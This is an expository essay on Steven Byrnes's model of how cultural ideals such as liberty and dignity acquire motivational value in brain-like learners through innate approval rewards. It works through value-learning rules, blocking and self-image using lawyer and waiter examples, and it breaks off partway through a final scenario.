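# How abstract cultural ideals acquire motivational force through innate social rewards in brain-like learning

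## What it means for a learner to want an ideal

An ideal is an abstract concept of something worth upholding, such as liberty or dignity, that people pick up from their culture. Two people can share the concept and still differ greatly in what they will do for it. Suppose a lawyer thinks nobody should lose the right to speak, so she defends a speaker whose views disgust her, knowing that her firm will probably fire her for it. Her colleague can define free speech better than she can, and he knows the leading cases, the usual exceptions and the names of people who went to prison for the principle, but he would not make even a small sacrifice for it.

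The two differ in motivation, which needs explaining because no gene could specify a concept like free speech. One explanation is that the brain learns to attach value to ideas that a person meets alongside approval, admiration or shame, until the ideas themselves become attractive or repellent. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, develops a version of this explanation in two series of online posts, *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* and the *Valence series*. His interest is partly practical, because engineers may one day build a *brain-like AGI*, a hypothetical general AI that learns by the same broad method as the human brain. Whether such a machine would care about liberty or, like the lawyer's colleague, merely be well informed about it depends on how wanting works in that kind of learner.

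### The parts of a brain-like learner

Byrnes holds that the brain runs *model-based reinforcement learning*. Reinforcement learning is learning from reward and punishment, and "model-based" means that the learner also learns to predict the world and uses those predictions to choose. In the introduction to the *Valence series*, he argues for this using the example of a ball. Someone who expects a ball to bounce, and sees that it doesn't, will expect less bounce from it next time. If he wants a bouncy ball, he will buy a different one. If he drops a ball on his foot to see what happens, and it hurts, he probably won't do it again, and he will come to think of it as a bad idea.

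This story involves four parts of the learner. The *reward function* is built in and marks what is happening now as good or bad. In people it consists of the innate drives, and here it marks the pain in the foot as bad. The *world-model* is the learned store of concepts and predictions, including the prediction about the bounce. The *value estimator*, also learned, estimates how good or bad a thought, plan or situation is, so dropping the ball later seems a bad idea before any pain arrives. *Planning* is the search through imagined actions for one that the value estimator rates well, such as buying another ball.

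This evaluation produces *valence*, a single positive or negative number that the brain assigns to the current thought. The brain tends to keep a thought with positive valence and, if the thought is a plan to act, to carry it out. If the valence is strongly negative, another thought tends to replace it. Valence often equals the value estimator's guess, though innate circuits can overrule it, as Byrnes explains in *Valence & Normativity* (revised 2026).

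A belief about free speech is part of the world-model, while a want is part of the value estimator. Byrnes illustrates the separation with getting out of bed. His world-model can represent getting up and staying in bed equally well, and valence determines which one happens. Similarly, the lawyer's colleague can picture the speaker with or without a defender, probably in more legal detail than she can, but no amount of extra detail gives him a preference between the two.

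The world-model can even hold accurate knowledge about wanting. On Byrnes's account, it receives a copy of the valence signal and learns to predict that signal, much as it learns to predict sights and sounds. A person can therefore imagine being furious while his pulse rises only slightly. Similarly, the colleague might describe exactly how a passionate defender of free speech feels while feeling almost none of it. This limits what researchers can learn by questioning people or machines, because a fluent account of why liberty matters is good evidence about a learner's world-model but weak evidence about its value estimator.

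### Why the genome cannot point at liberty

Mice run from birds without having to learn to. According to Byrnes's *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), an innate circuit in the brainstem detects expanding dark shapes in the upper visual field, which are often incoming birds, and makes the mouse run. Evolution could build that circuit because signals from the eye reach the brainstem by much the same route in every mouse.

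Liberty has no distinctive look, sound or smell. A person who has the concept holds it as some pattern of connections in the cortex. Byrnes argues in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026) that the cortex *learns from scratch*, meaning that it starts out producing nothing useful to the organism, like an artificial neural network with random settings, and acquires its content within a lifetime. He says more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns this way. The main exceptions are the hypothalamus and the brainstem, where he locates the innate drives.

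Under the hypothesis, genes still fix the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and the periods when learning runs fastest. But they cannot wire a reward to the neurons for "liberty", because which neurons those are depends on the person's life, and some people never acquire the concept at all. Byrnes points out that the limit holds even for "have lots of descendants". Genes that made this idea attractive would have an obvious advantage, yet evolution had to work through other drives. A programmer who wanted a brain-like AGI to try to cure Alzheimer's disease would face the same difficulty. She would have to attach motivation to a concept that is unlabelled in an enormous learned data structure, or that does not exist yet because training has only begun.

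People blind from birth are evidence against the idea that concepts end up in roughly the same place in everyone's brain, where genes could target them. Their cortex develops a markedly different layout, so a circuit wired to the usual site of the concept of a person, for example, would probably not reach that concept in them, yet they still care about other people.

How learned concepts become connected to innate reactions is a version of what cognitive scientists call the *symbol grounding problem*. One answer is that learning makes the connection. Byrnes accepts this in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025), but he insists that it explains nothing until someone specifies the signal that trains the connection. He proposes such a signal for imprinting in geese. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a salient object and then follows it around. Byrnes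 suggests that a crude innate detector for mother-like things trains a learned detector during those hours, after which the learned detector works alone. The innate detector must be crude, since goslings without a mother have imprinted on boots and boxes.

Nobody has proposed even a crude detector of that sort for liberty, and it is hard to imagine one. For liberty to motivate anyone, it has to get its value from something that innate circuits can register, and Byrnes's main candidate is approval. But approval has a grounding problem too. Byrnes imagines an acquaintance making a remark about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid. To feel insulted, he has to understand the grammar and the politics and guess what she meant, all of which depends on learning. He has ideas about how an innate circuit might detect such a slight, but he concedes that there may be no solution, in which case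 the learning-from-scratch hypothesis is wrong.

An innate drive is therefore not a goal. "I want to get out of debt" is a goal, and nobody can have it without a concept of debt, which the innate circuits lack. When Byrnes speaks of an altruism-related drive, he means only whatever innate circuitry leads people to sometimes find helping attractive, and he does not expect innate circuits to match English words one for one. *Approval Reward* is his name for a proposed innate reward that fires when someone who matters to us seems to feel good or bad about us. Likewise, this drive does not contain the goal of being admired, let alone the goal of protecting free speech. The goals a person develops from it depend on the concepts he has learned and the people he spends time with. If Byrnes is right, the same drive could help lead people to champion free speech in one town and censorship in another.

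### Three outcomes and three tests

A learner that has encountered an ideal may end up with *belief without motivational pull*. Like the lawyer's colleague, it knows the ideal and who admires it, but this knowledge does not move it to act. Or the ideal may acquire *instrumental value*, so that the learner pursues it because it leads to something else, as when a columnist defends free speech because his readers love him for it. Or the ideal may become a *terminal value*, which the learner pursues for its own sake, as the lawyer appears to.

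Instrumental and terminal value can be very hard to distinguish by behaviour alone. Byrnes gives the example of curiosity. He thinks an AGI would need an innate curiosity drive early in training, or it would never learn much. A mature AGI trying to invent a better solar cell might seek out surprises just as eagerly without that drive, because it has learned that new information tends to help with solar cells. The behaviour looks the same as long as new information still helps.

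A terminal desire can also be learned. On the approval account, every ideal ultimately gets its motivational force from the reward function, and the lawyer may have come to love free speech only because a teacher she admired did. Whether her desire is terminal depends on whether its valence now comes from the prospect of the speaker going free or from the prospect of what people will think of her. Both may be present. Byrnes treats valence as a property of a thought, so one action can have several valences depending on how a person thinks of it. Going to the gym can be appealing when thought of as keeping a New Year's resolution and unappealing when thought of as visiting a loud, cold, smelly room. If someone goes, we can infer only that some aspect of going was attractive enough. Similarly, we can't tell why a person defended free speech just from the fact that she did.

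Three tests narrow it down:

- **The no-audience test.** Does the ideal move the learner when no approval is in prospect?
- **The persistence test.** Does the ideal go on moving the learner after approval stops?
- **The sacrifice test.** Will the learner give up other goods for the ideal?

| | No audience | After approval stops | Sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief without motivational pull | Does nothing | Still does nothing | Gives up nothing |
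| Instrumental value (for approval) | Stops | Fades as the learner finds out | Pays up to what the approval is worth |
| Terminal value | Still acts | Keeps acting | Pays with nothing in return |

Each test has a weakness. Imagined approval may reward people even when they are alone, so guaranteeing anonymity does not necessarily remove approval. Persistence takes time to judge. A value estimator corrects its guesses through experience, so an ideal can keep its learned value for a while after approval stops, and people also stop wanting things they once wanted for their own sake. Sacrifice shows how strong a motive is but reveals little about its kind, since the columnist might turn down a better-paid job to keep his admiring readers. The most telling case is a costly act that nobody will hear of, by someone whose circle stopped caring about the ideal years ago.

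### How much of the brain model is established

The brain model used here is a hypothesis, though parts of it rest on decades of work. *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour* (Lockwood and Klein-Flügge, 2020) reviews the core that most researchers in the field share. People learn from *prediction errors*, the gaps between the reward they expected and the reward they got, and short bursts of activity in dopamine neurons of the midbrain encode these errors. When Lockwood and Klein-Flügge pooled 93 brain-imaging studies of prediction error, the ventral striatum, deep in the forebrain, responded most robustly. It tracks prediction errors in both social and non-social tasks, as the approval account requires. Other studies link the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, to how much people value their options. The distinction between model-based learning and a simpler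 kind that repeats whatever has been rewarded is also standard.

In a typical experiment in this literature, however, a volunteer learns by trial and error which of two pictures pays more often, a far simpler task than building a career as a lawyer. The neuroscientist Amitai Shenhav has said that his own models work well for constrained laboratory tasks but poorly for ordinary activities such as holding a conversation. In a talk summarised in SensorimotorAI's *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis* (2026), he suggested that the brain may not represent goals explicitly. If so, the picture of a planner that searches for ways to reach a goal will need revision.

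The idea of valence has support well beyond Byrnes. The philosopher Peter Carruthers writes in *On Valence* that researchers increasingly regard it as the common currency of intuitive decisions, in humans and other animals. They still disagree about what it is. The conference abstract *Is valence a unitary and amodal natural kind?* (2026) lists philosophers who locate it in the content of a mental state, others who locate it in an attitude towards that content, and others who identify it with the state's role in the mind. Carruthers also has in mind the pleasant or unpleasant side of experience, which Byrnes distinguishes from valence in his own sense, so these writers agree less than their shared use of the word suggests.

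Learning from scratch is more contentious, and Byrnes is unsure how far it departs from the mainstream. He counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly among its likely supporters and most evolutionary psychologists among its opponents. Some of his evidence comes from newborns, whose movements several researchers attribute mainly to circuits below the cortex. He also argues that a genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify the exact connections of each of the cerebellum's roughly 50 billion granule cells. But he is confident mostly because the hypothesis has so often led him to explanations he finds satisfying. That should carry less weight with other people, since he both devises the explanations and judges them.

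The best-known opposing case is Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett's *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas* (2005). They argue that the senses cannot detect value in the world. The same infant is an object of care to one animal and a meal to another, so no general-purpose learning procedure could infer the infant's value from observation, and evolution must have supplied some of it. Byrnes would agree with this much. Tooby and colleagues also argue that motivation requires innate concepts, citing city children, who often come to fear snakes and spiders but rarely cars or stoves. This example hardly weakens Byrnes's position, because a snake has a characteristic look that a brainstem circuit could detect, and he counts fear of snakes among the innate reactions himself. Their example of the urge to punish free riders is harder for him to explain, since free riding has no characteristic look.

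Tooby and colleagues say that the real debate is over the size of the innate core. That debate matters less for liberty than one might expect, because their own examples of what the core contains include a preference for approval over disapproval but nothing that resembles liberty or dignity. Even on their view, a modern political ideal would probably have to acquire much of its motivational force through learning.

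The rest of the theory is Byrnes's own: the way he divides the brain, the hundreds or thousands of separate learned predictors that he thinks connect concepts to innate reactions, and Approval Reward. A sympathetic assessment in the magazine Asterisk cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, roughly where Byrnes's model would put most of the innate complexity. It also cites work on circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that help to control loneliness and mating. However, it calls the theory "far from validated in its details" and suggests that proper tests may need very large brain-mapping projects. The mouse findings make innate social drives in the human hypothalamus more plausible, but they do not bear on whether such a drive could make an abstract idea attractive.

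## How approval can give value to an abstract concept

Suppose the lawyer who defends the unpopular speaker once admired a teacher who was visibly pleased whenever she spoke up for liberty in class. An innate reward for approval could have marked those moments as good. Yet years later, the idea of liberty moves her in a case the teacher never heard of. In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes explains how the value might transfer from those moments to the idea.

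He has changed his mind about the social drive that starts the process. His post *Valence & Liking / Admiring* argued for an innate drive to feel liked and admired, but in June 2026 he added a notice saying that very little of it still seemed worth reading. He now refers readers to his later work on Approval Reward. The learning process still works after this change, because it needs only some innate signal that arrives when approval does.

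### How value passes from one thought to the next

When no innate drive is setting the value of the current thought, the brain relies on the value estimator's output, which reflects the valence that similar thoughts had before. If opening Twitter often leads immediately to the sight of a "like", the estimate for opening Twitter moves towards the value of seeing the like. Likewise, if one thought often leads straight to another, the estimate for the earlier thought moves towards the value of the later one. The gap has to be short, a fraction of a second on Byrnes's account, so it matters whether the student is still thinking about liberty when the teacher smiles. The student can also go on learning at home, whenever thinking about liberty reminds her of the smile.

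When two thoughts keep alternating, their values move closer together. If the reluctant gym-goer keeps switching between thoughts of his resolution and thoughts of the noise and cold, Byrnes expects the resolution to become a little less attractive and the noise and cold a little less off-putting.

Abstract concepts can also get value from sources other than approval. Byrnes thinks the appeal of justice for the oppressed comes from several innate social drives, including those behind compassion and revenge. An argument can also give a concept value if it connects the concept to something the listener already cares about. Byrnes imagines telling someone that it is important to wear trousers with an even number of belt loops. When she asks why, he can only reply that otherwise the number would be odd, which doesn't persuade her. If he tells her instead that some principle would bring justice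 to the oppressed, she may well be interested, because justice for the oppressed already has positive valence for her.

### The value of a thought as a sum of its parts

Liberty is rarely the whole of a thought. It usually comes up as one part of a larger one, such as "I could take this case". Byrnes proposes, as a simple model, that the estimated value of a thought is roughly a weighted sum of the values of its parts:

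V(thought) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Here each v is the learned value of one part of the thought, and each w is that part's weight. In his example, you imagine a teddy bear on your bed, and the estimate draws on the value you attach to that bear, to teddy bears in general, to things on your bed and to fuzzy things. The weights depend on which aspects you pay attention to.

A liked concept therefore works as a learned rule of thumb. If "liberty" has a positive value for someone, a plan or imagined future seems more attractive the more it involves liberty or resembles other things the person considers examples of liberty. This holds even if nobody has approved of that particular plan or thought of it before, so praise in a classroom can affect a decision about a court case decades later.

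The person also doesn't have to remember the praise. Byrnes likes the moon, and he says its coolness feels to him like a property of the moon itself, although his brain has merely learned to raise the valence of thoughts about the moon. Likewise, the lawyer would probably say that liberty is simply good, and she might not think of the teacher.

The sum seems to give the wrong result when people enjoy the thought of opposing something they hate. "I will fight censorship" includes the concept of censorship, so the more the lawyer dislikes censorship, the less she should like the idea of fighting it. In fact, she likes it more. One of Byrnes's answers is that "censorship as the object of my righteous anger" is a separate concept with a positive value. That may be true, but any counterexample to the sum can be explained away by positing another concept.

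In June 2026 Byrnes rewrote the rest of his answer. He now says that only the value estimator's guess is roughly a sum. When an innate drive overrides the guess, the sum no longer applies, and one has to study that particular drive. He thinks such overrides explain why people enjoy imagining an enemy's defeat. He offers two possible explanations for the appeal of avoiding something bad, such as a traffic jam. The driver may mostly be imagining clear roads, which are attractive anyway, or she may alternate between picturing the jam and dismissing it, with a feeling of relief that probably does involve innate drives. Byrnes says he has not worked out all the details, and he thinks some of them might be harmful to publish.

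The revision is an improvement because it ties the exceptions to circuits that researchers might one day find. It also means the sum explains less. Some people may campaign for liberty largely for the pleasure of beating its enemies, and on the revised view the sum would not describe their motivation well.

### Twenty pairings with approval

Byrnes puts no numbers on any of this. The figures that follow come from applying a standard learning rule to his account, and they are illustrations rather than measurements. The rule is

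V ← V + α(target − V)

where V is the current estimate, the target is what the latest experience suggests the estimate should have been, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The part in brackets is the prediction error. Lockwood and Klein-Flügge present the rule as the simplest model in their field, with the reward received as the target. They note that the error can be social, such as the gap between expecting someone to like you and finding out whether they do.

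Let α be 0.1, let the teacher's approval be worth 1, and let "liberty" start at 0. Assume for now that nothing else on the student's mind could have predicted the approval. The first time approval follows a thought of liberty, the error is 1 and the estimate rises to 0.1. The second time, the error is 0.9 and the estimate rises to 0.19. Each pairing closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so after n pairings

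V = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

which is about 0.65 after 10 pairings and 0.88 after 20. The second ten add much less than the first ten because the approval has become less surprising. Disapproval works the same way with the sign reversed. If the teacher responded to every kind word about censorship with contempt worth −1, "censorship" would fall to −0.88 after 20 pairings.

The learning rate affects how quickly an ideal gains and loses value. With α at 0.9, one pairing would raise the value of "liberty" to 0.9, but one later experience worth 0 would lower it to 0.09. Lockwood and Klein-Flügge show that a learner with such a high rate responds to the last outcome or two and hardly at all to earlier ones. Someone who learned that fast could acquire an ideal in an afternoon but would probably not keep it for long.

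Reading that people admire liberty is a poor substitute for experiencing approval paired with the concept. Byrnes has never taken cocaine, and though he is confident it would give him very intense feelings, he is mostly indifferent when he imagines taking it. He concludes that the brain's value learning responds strongly to first-hand experience and only weakly to hearsay. The lawyer's colleague may likewise have learned about free speech mostly through hearsay.

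### What happens when the approval stops

Suppose the student leaves school with a value estimate of 0.88 for "liberty" and then spends her time with people who have no interest in it. She still thinks about liberty now and then, but nobody approves. How the estimate changes depends on the target the learner uses when no approval arrives.

The reward function may assign 0 to each later thought of liberty. The target is then 0, so each thought lowers the value estimate by a tenth, a decline psychologists call *extinction*. After 10 such thoughts, the estimate is 0.88 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.31.

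The reward function may instead give no signal. If the learner then uses its own estimate as the target, the error is V − V = 0, and "liberty" stays at 0.88 however often she thinks about it. Byrnes thinks this normally happens when innate drives do not intervene, and he calls the estimate "a self-fulfilling prophecy".

The two futures differ because getting a score of zero is different from getting no score. In textbook reinforcement learning, the value of a situation is the total future reward the learner expects, usually with later rewards counting for less. A textbook learner that never receives approval again will therefore eventually stop expecting any from liberty, and liberty will lose the value that came from approval. Byrnes thinks the brain's estimate is closer to a guess at the next innate judgement, whenever that comes, so a long stretch without one teaches the learner very little.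 He points out that stubbing a toe does not seem twice as bad in retrospect if it hurt for 40 seconds rather than 20, as it might if the brain added up the pain over time. This is fairly weak evidence, and he acknowledges that a more complicated reward function could produce the same result.

Byrnes also describes a case in which innate circuits seem to intervene because nothing is happening. As a schoolboy, the psychiatrist David Burns got over his fear of heights by standing terrified at the top of a tall ladder until, after about 15 minutes, the fear suddenly disappeared. Byrnes suggests that the brainstem eventually cancelled the alarm, which corrected the learned prediction behind it. If some circuit cancels unfulfilled expectations of approval in the same way, ideals should fade once their admirers are gone; otherwise, they could last for decades.

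Most lives would probably fall somewhere in between. If the reward function marked one thought of liberty in ten as worth 0 and gave no signal for the rest, the value would take about 70 thoughts to halve instead of about 7. The estimate can also drift without reward, because the value of the next thought can serve as the target. Suppose the student joins a civil liberties group, and thoughts of liberty start leading straight to thoughts of its committee meetings, which are worth 0.2 to her. After 10 repetitions, the value of "liberty" would fall to about 0.44. Imagined approval could raise it again in the same way.

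### How the stored value tips a plan

Years later the lawyer considers taking the speaker's case. Suppose the thought has three parts. Defending liberty has a weight of 0.5. Losing her job has a weight of 0.3 and a value of −0.8, and long evenings of preparation have a weight of 0.2 and a value of −0.3. The two drawbacks contribute −0.24 and −0.06, for a total of −0.30. Liberty contributes half its stored value, so the plan's total value is positive only if liberty's stored value is above 0.6.

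| Her history with "liberty" | Stored value | Value of the plan | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pairings with approval | 0 | −0.30 | Declines |
| 10 pairings | 0.65 | +0.03 | Takes the case, barely |
| 20 pairings | 0.88 | +0.14 | Takes the case |
| 20 pairings, then 10 thoughts worth 0 | 0.31 | −0.15 | Declines |
| 20 pairings, then 10 thoughts with no signal | 0.88 | +0.14 | Takes the case |

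Her colleague belongs in the top row, however much he knows about the case.

Approval shaped the stored value long ago, but the lawyer's calculation now includes no expected approval, so she would decide the same way even if nobody would ever find out. On this account, an ideal that began with approval could pass both the no-audience test and the persistence test, provided that the stored value has not faded.

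The weights can change even when the stored values do not. Suppose a worried friend makes her dwell on her mortgage, so that losing her job has a weight of 0.6 and liberty only 0.2. The plan is now worth about −0.36, and she turns the case down. The stored value of "liberty" is still 0.88, so her refusal doesn't mean she has stopped caring about it.

### How the learning can fail

So far "liberty" has been the only thing that could predict the teacher's approval. In a real classroom there would be many others, including the teacher herself, the room and the student's pleasure in her own eloquence. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for learning from several cues at once. The learner adds up the values of all the cues present to predict the reward, and the error in that prediction updates the value of each cue. Byrnes's weighted sum has the same form.

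Now suppose the teacher is so warm that her presence alone predicts approval at its full value of 1. When the student speaks up for liberty and she approves, the error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so "liberty" gains no value, however often this happens. Psychologists call this effect *blocking* and have observed it in conditioning experiments. Byrnes briefly mentions blocking when he discusses how the brain assigns credit, but its application to ideals here is an inference from the standard rule, not his own argument.

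Partial blocking is more realistic. With α still at 0.1 for each cue, and 20 pairings of "liberty" with approval in every case, the outcome depends heavily on who does the approving:

- If the teacher has already approved of the student 20 times for other things, her presence is worth 0.88 at the start, and "liberty" reaches only about 0.06.
- If the teacher is new, the two cues share the credit equally and "liberty" reaches about 0.49.
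- If the approval comes from 20 different people, none of whom the student has learned to expect it from, "liberty" reaches 0.88.

She would go on to take the speaker's case only in the last of these situations. The rule therefore predicts, a little surprisingly, that a teacher who is delighted with everything her students do will pass on her ideals less effectively than a reserved one who shows approval only when somebody stands up for liberty. The reserved teacher's students learn that her presence alone doesn't predict approval, and they eventually credit the approval entirely to "liberty". An ideal should also spread better when many people approve of it than when one beloved person does.

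Blocking may not be permanent, though, because value can also pass between thoughts. The student whose "liberty" reached only 0.06 finished those lessons with the thought of her teacher at about 0.94. If she later thinks about liberty at home and the teacher comes to mind a moment afterwards, the value of that second thought becomes the learning target for "liberty". After 10 such recollections, "liberty" would stand at about 0.63, assuming that the thought of the teacher kept its value.

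### Mill on money and virtue

John Stuart Mill described a similar process in chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1863). He argued that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end, but some people want virtue for its own sake, which looked like a counterexample. Mill answered by comparing virtue to money. Money is originally desirable only for what it will buy, yet people often come to want it for itself, and to want to have it more than they want to spend it. Similarly, he thought, people first want virtue because it leads to pleasure and protects them from pain, and through that association they may come to feel that it is good in itself. Virtue is then part of their happiness, so Mill saw no conflict with his principle.

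Byrnes gives an everyday example of the same change. When he first owned a smartphone, he took it out of his pocket only to check Twitter. After a while he found himself taking it out with no idea why, because the act had acquired a value of its own. He infers that the brain makes no deep distinction between instrumental and final preferences, and that it treats a highly valued thought the same way wherever the value came from. If he is right, an instrumental preference can become a final one without any special step, because the learner keeps wanting the thing after it stops thinking of the reason.

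Mill and Byrnes disagree about pleasure. Mill holds that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are two parts of the same phenomenon, so people who love virtue must take pleasure in having it or feel pain at lacking it. Byrnes separates valence from pleasure. In the introduction to the *Valence series*, he describes climbing the stairs to fetch a sweater, which is not particularly pleasant, but the thought of getting the sweater motivates him to keep going. Similarly, the lawyer could be strongly motivated to defend the speaker and be miserable doing it.

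This makes grim sacrifices easier to explain, but a sacrifice for liberty cannot by itself confirm Byrnes's theory, because he says it should feel almost tautological that people do what has positive valence. The evidence has to come from the parts of the theory that could turn out to be wrong, such as its claims about how valence is learned.

Mill gives no learning rule, but he observes that the love of money often keeps growing while the desires that money once served are fading. That fits a self-confirming estimate better than it fits extinction. In chapter 3, however, he warns that entirely artificial moral associations tend to dissolve when educated people analyse them. He expects moral associations to survive only if they fit some natural sentiment, and he thinks the desire to live in unity with other people is one. The update rule suggests how analysis might weaken an association.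 If the lawyer thinks of liberty and then immediately thinks "I only care about this because my teacher smiled at me", the second thought becomes the target, and it may not be worth much to her.

### Whether liking liberty settles anything

Even if approval can make "liberty" attractive, it is not obvious what this commits anyone to doing. Scott Alexander raised the general problem in his Slate Star Codex post *Ethnic Tension And Meaningless Arguments* (2014). He observes that most people can say whether they are pro-Israel or pro-Palestine. He compares declaring oneself pro-Israel to waving a little flag and cheering, rather than making a claim about a fact, a moral principle or a policy. For example, someone may support a two-state solution with a border along a particular parallel, but nobody can say exactly how far the border would have to move before the proposal went from pro-Israel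 to pro-Palestine.

Liberty has the same problem. The lawyer's firm could say that it is also defending liberty, in its case the freedom to choose whom it employs. The partners may love liberty as much as she does and have learned to love it from equally inspiring teachers.

Byrnes agrees with most of this. He says that the valence of a concept is not a meaningful judgement about anything in particular, and arguments over whether to be for or against capitalism often annoy him. He and a friend tend to agree about specific economic policies, although "capitalism" has a strongly negative valence for the friend and a positive one for him. They also disagree about what counts as capitalism, and the two disagreements mostly cancel out. "Religion" covers everything from ancient Shinto rituals to a Pope-themed trinket he bought at the Vatican, so the things it covers are unlikely to be all good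 or all bad. People who feel strongly about such a broad concept tend either to misjudge particular cases or to redefine the concept, insisting that whatever does not fit is "not really religion".

His reply is that people cannot do without such rules of thumb, because the brain would have no way to rate new plans without learned rules. A concept's valence is one input to the estimates that determine a choice. He concedes that the idea of a plan "involving" a concept is more complex than it sounds. The lawyer and the partners, for example, could give "liberty" the same value and still disagree about which plan it favours.

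Byrnes also thinks arguments over vague concepts can change people's values. Alexander describes these arguments as a game in which one player links "Israel" with as many good things as possible and the other links it with as many bad things. Byrnes thinks each player prompts the other to think of cases where the disputed rule of thumb agrees or clashes with the other's existing rules. The other player's brain then relies on the disputed rule more or less than before.

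He advises asking for specifics. For example, someone with strong feelings about communism should ask whether she means Stalin's, Deng's or that of small hunter-gatherer bands. He expects this habit to gradually shift value from broad concepts to narrower features that give better guidance. After enough cases, the lawyer may be motivated less by "liberty" than by the idea that nobody should be silenced for giving offence, which is much more useful for deciding which clients to accept.

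## How imagined approval makes an ideal part of a self-image

So far the approval has come from real people, such as the teacher who smiled when her student spoke up for liberty. But people also stick to their ideals when they are alone, and they feel proud or ashamed of things that nobody else will learn about. Byrnes's explanation is that people can trigger Approval Reward without a real audience, by imagining how they look to someone they admire.

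Suppose a young waiter looks up to the older staff at his first restaurant. They often tell the story of a colleague who walked out mid-shift because the owner had ordered her to apologise to a customer who had insulted her. They say she had dignity, and the waiter can see how much they admire her for it.

### From someone's feeling to a reward

The waiter's brain has to detect approval before he can enjoy it. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes suggests that innate detectors for things like faces, speech sounds and soft touch help the brain recognise other people. The brain then has to guess what they feel. Byrnes thinks people learn concepts of emotion from their own emotions and apply them to others, so the waiter recognises the head waiter's delight partly because he has felt delight himself.

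What the guess is worth depends on whether the waiter sees the person as a friend or an enemy, and on how much the person seems to matter. Byrnes links the second of these to the brief jolt of bodily arousal that people feel on meeting someone important. He describes all this in words, but a rough formula captures it:

reward = friendliness × importance × feeling

Friendliness and feeling range from −1 to 1, and importance from 0 to 1. If the head waiter (0.9 for friendliness, 0.8 for importance) is fairly pleased with the waiter (0.5), the reward is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. A passing customer (0.3 and 0.1) who is just as pleased produces a reward of only 0.015. If a hostile manager (−0.5 and 0.8) is displeased with the waiter (−0.5), the minus signs cancel and the waiter gets a reward of 0.2 for annoying the manager.

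According to Byrnes's *Social drives 1* (2025), the same circuit produces four kinds of reward, depending on whether the other person is thinking about you:

| | Thinking about you | Not thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Approval Reward: their good opinion feels good | Sympathy Reward: their happiness feels good |
| **Enemy** | Provocation Reward: picking a fight with them feels good | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering feels good |

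As far as Byrnes knows, nobody has found the neurons that would encode friend and enemy. He guesses that they are two of the hundreds of small cell groups in the hypothalamus that researchers have not yet studied.

The weighting by importance helps explain whose ideals people adopt. Byrnes observes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds but ignore or deliberately offend 40-year-olds. He also thinks people who see themselves as rebels are nearly always following somebody's norms, perhaps those of a film character or a historical figure.

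Byrnes thinks the main attraction of bringing a friend good news is that she will be happy when he tells her, and any gain in her opinion of him is a bonus. He partly disagrees with writers who hold that people want approval because it raises their standing, but he calls this a minor dispute because both views predict much the same behaviour. The dispute may matter more for ideals, because the waiter learns to value dignity if he is thinking about it when the head waiter beams at him, or his position among the staff if he is thinking about that instead.

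### Why imagining approval is enough

Suppose someone important said something confusing to you an hour ago, and you have just realised it was a compliment. That thought alone makes you feel good now.

Byrnes uses a spider to explain how this could work. An innate circuit can detect a big spider in view and punish the brain for being near it, but it cannot directly detect one that has crawled behind the sofa. If the punishment stopped whenever the spider was out of sight, people would learn to solve the problem by closing their eyes. Byrnes therefore proposes that some learned predictors feed into the reward function itself. They respond to the thought of a hidden spider because it resembles the sight of one, and the brain then receives a real punishment signal. On his account, similar predictors respond to the thought of an absent friend.

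Imagined approval could help to explain how long an ideal lasts. Byrnes's self-confirming value estimate would let an ideal survive for years without approval, but in *Social drives 1*, he says that people promptly unlearn a desire when it fails to predict reward. The two claims are hard to reconcile if the absence of a signal counts as failure. The conflict matters less if imagined approval produces real reward. Whenever the waiter pictures the head waiter approving of something dignified, he gets the reward that "dignity" predicts, even if the two men haven't spoken in years.

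It is less clear whether imagined approval can sustain an ideal indefinitely. Byrnes imagines a pessimist and an optimist debating the question, and leaves it open. The pessimist argues that imagined approval needs occasional real approval to anchor it, because people start to think and behave badly when they lack social contact or hold unchecked power. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble, though one politician is weak evidence.

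### From pride to a self-image

Imagined approval is weaker than real approval, but it is available at any moment. Byrnes suspects that most people are more or less addicted to it. He would not be surprised if some people turned their attention to how they look from outside 10,000 times a day, often without noticing, though that number is a guess. His best evidence is his own strong urge to reread a post after somebody he respects praises it, even though rereading it is a waste of time. He now thinks he is faintly imagining that person enjoying each paragraph as he reads it.

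On this account, pride is often the feeling of imagined approval. Someone whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little proud when he puts on a pair, because he briefly imagines them seeing him. Shame works the same way when the imagined reaction is bad.

Self-image comes from thoughts in which people see themselves from outside, such as picturing yourself as somebody with an injured knee rather than just feeling the pain. These thoughts tend to feel good or bad depending on what the people you admire would think, because picturing yourself is close to picturing how others see you. Byrnes argues that people regard a desire as truly their own mostly when it seems good in such thoughts.

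He imagines wanting both to read in bed and to walk alone outdoors. If his friends admire walkers and find reading embarrassing, he will see the walk as what he really wants, and complain that he skipped it because he is addicted to a silly book. If his friends are bookish, he will complain that restlessness kept him from reading. The two desires may be equally strong in both cases, but he endorses a different one in each, so he uses willpower to support that one and would get rid of the other if he could.

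Other writers attribute the same pattern to an evolved instinct for self-deception, or to wishful thinking by people who would like to have admirable traits. Byrnes rejects the first explanation because he considers such an instinct neuroscientifically implausible. He no longer believes the second, but the explanation he replaced it with also rests largely on introspection.

### The offer after closing time

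Years later, the waiter is closing up alone at another restaurant. The last customer, a rich man who is leaving the country in the morning, offers him two months' wages to crawl across the floor and bark like a dog. The blinds are down, and the waiter lost touch with his old colleagues long ago.

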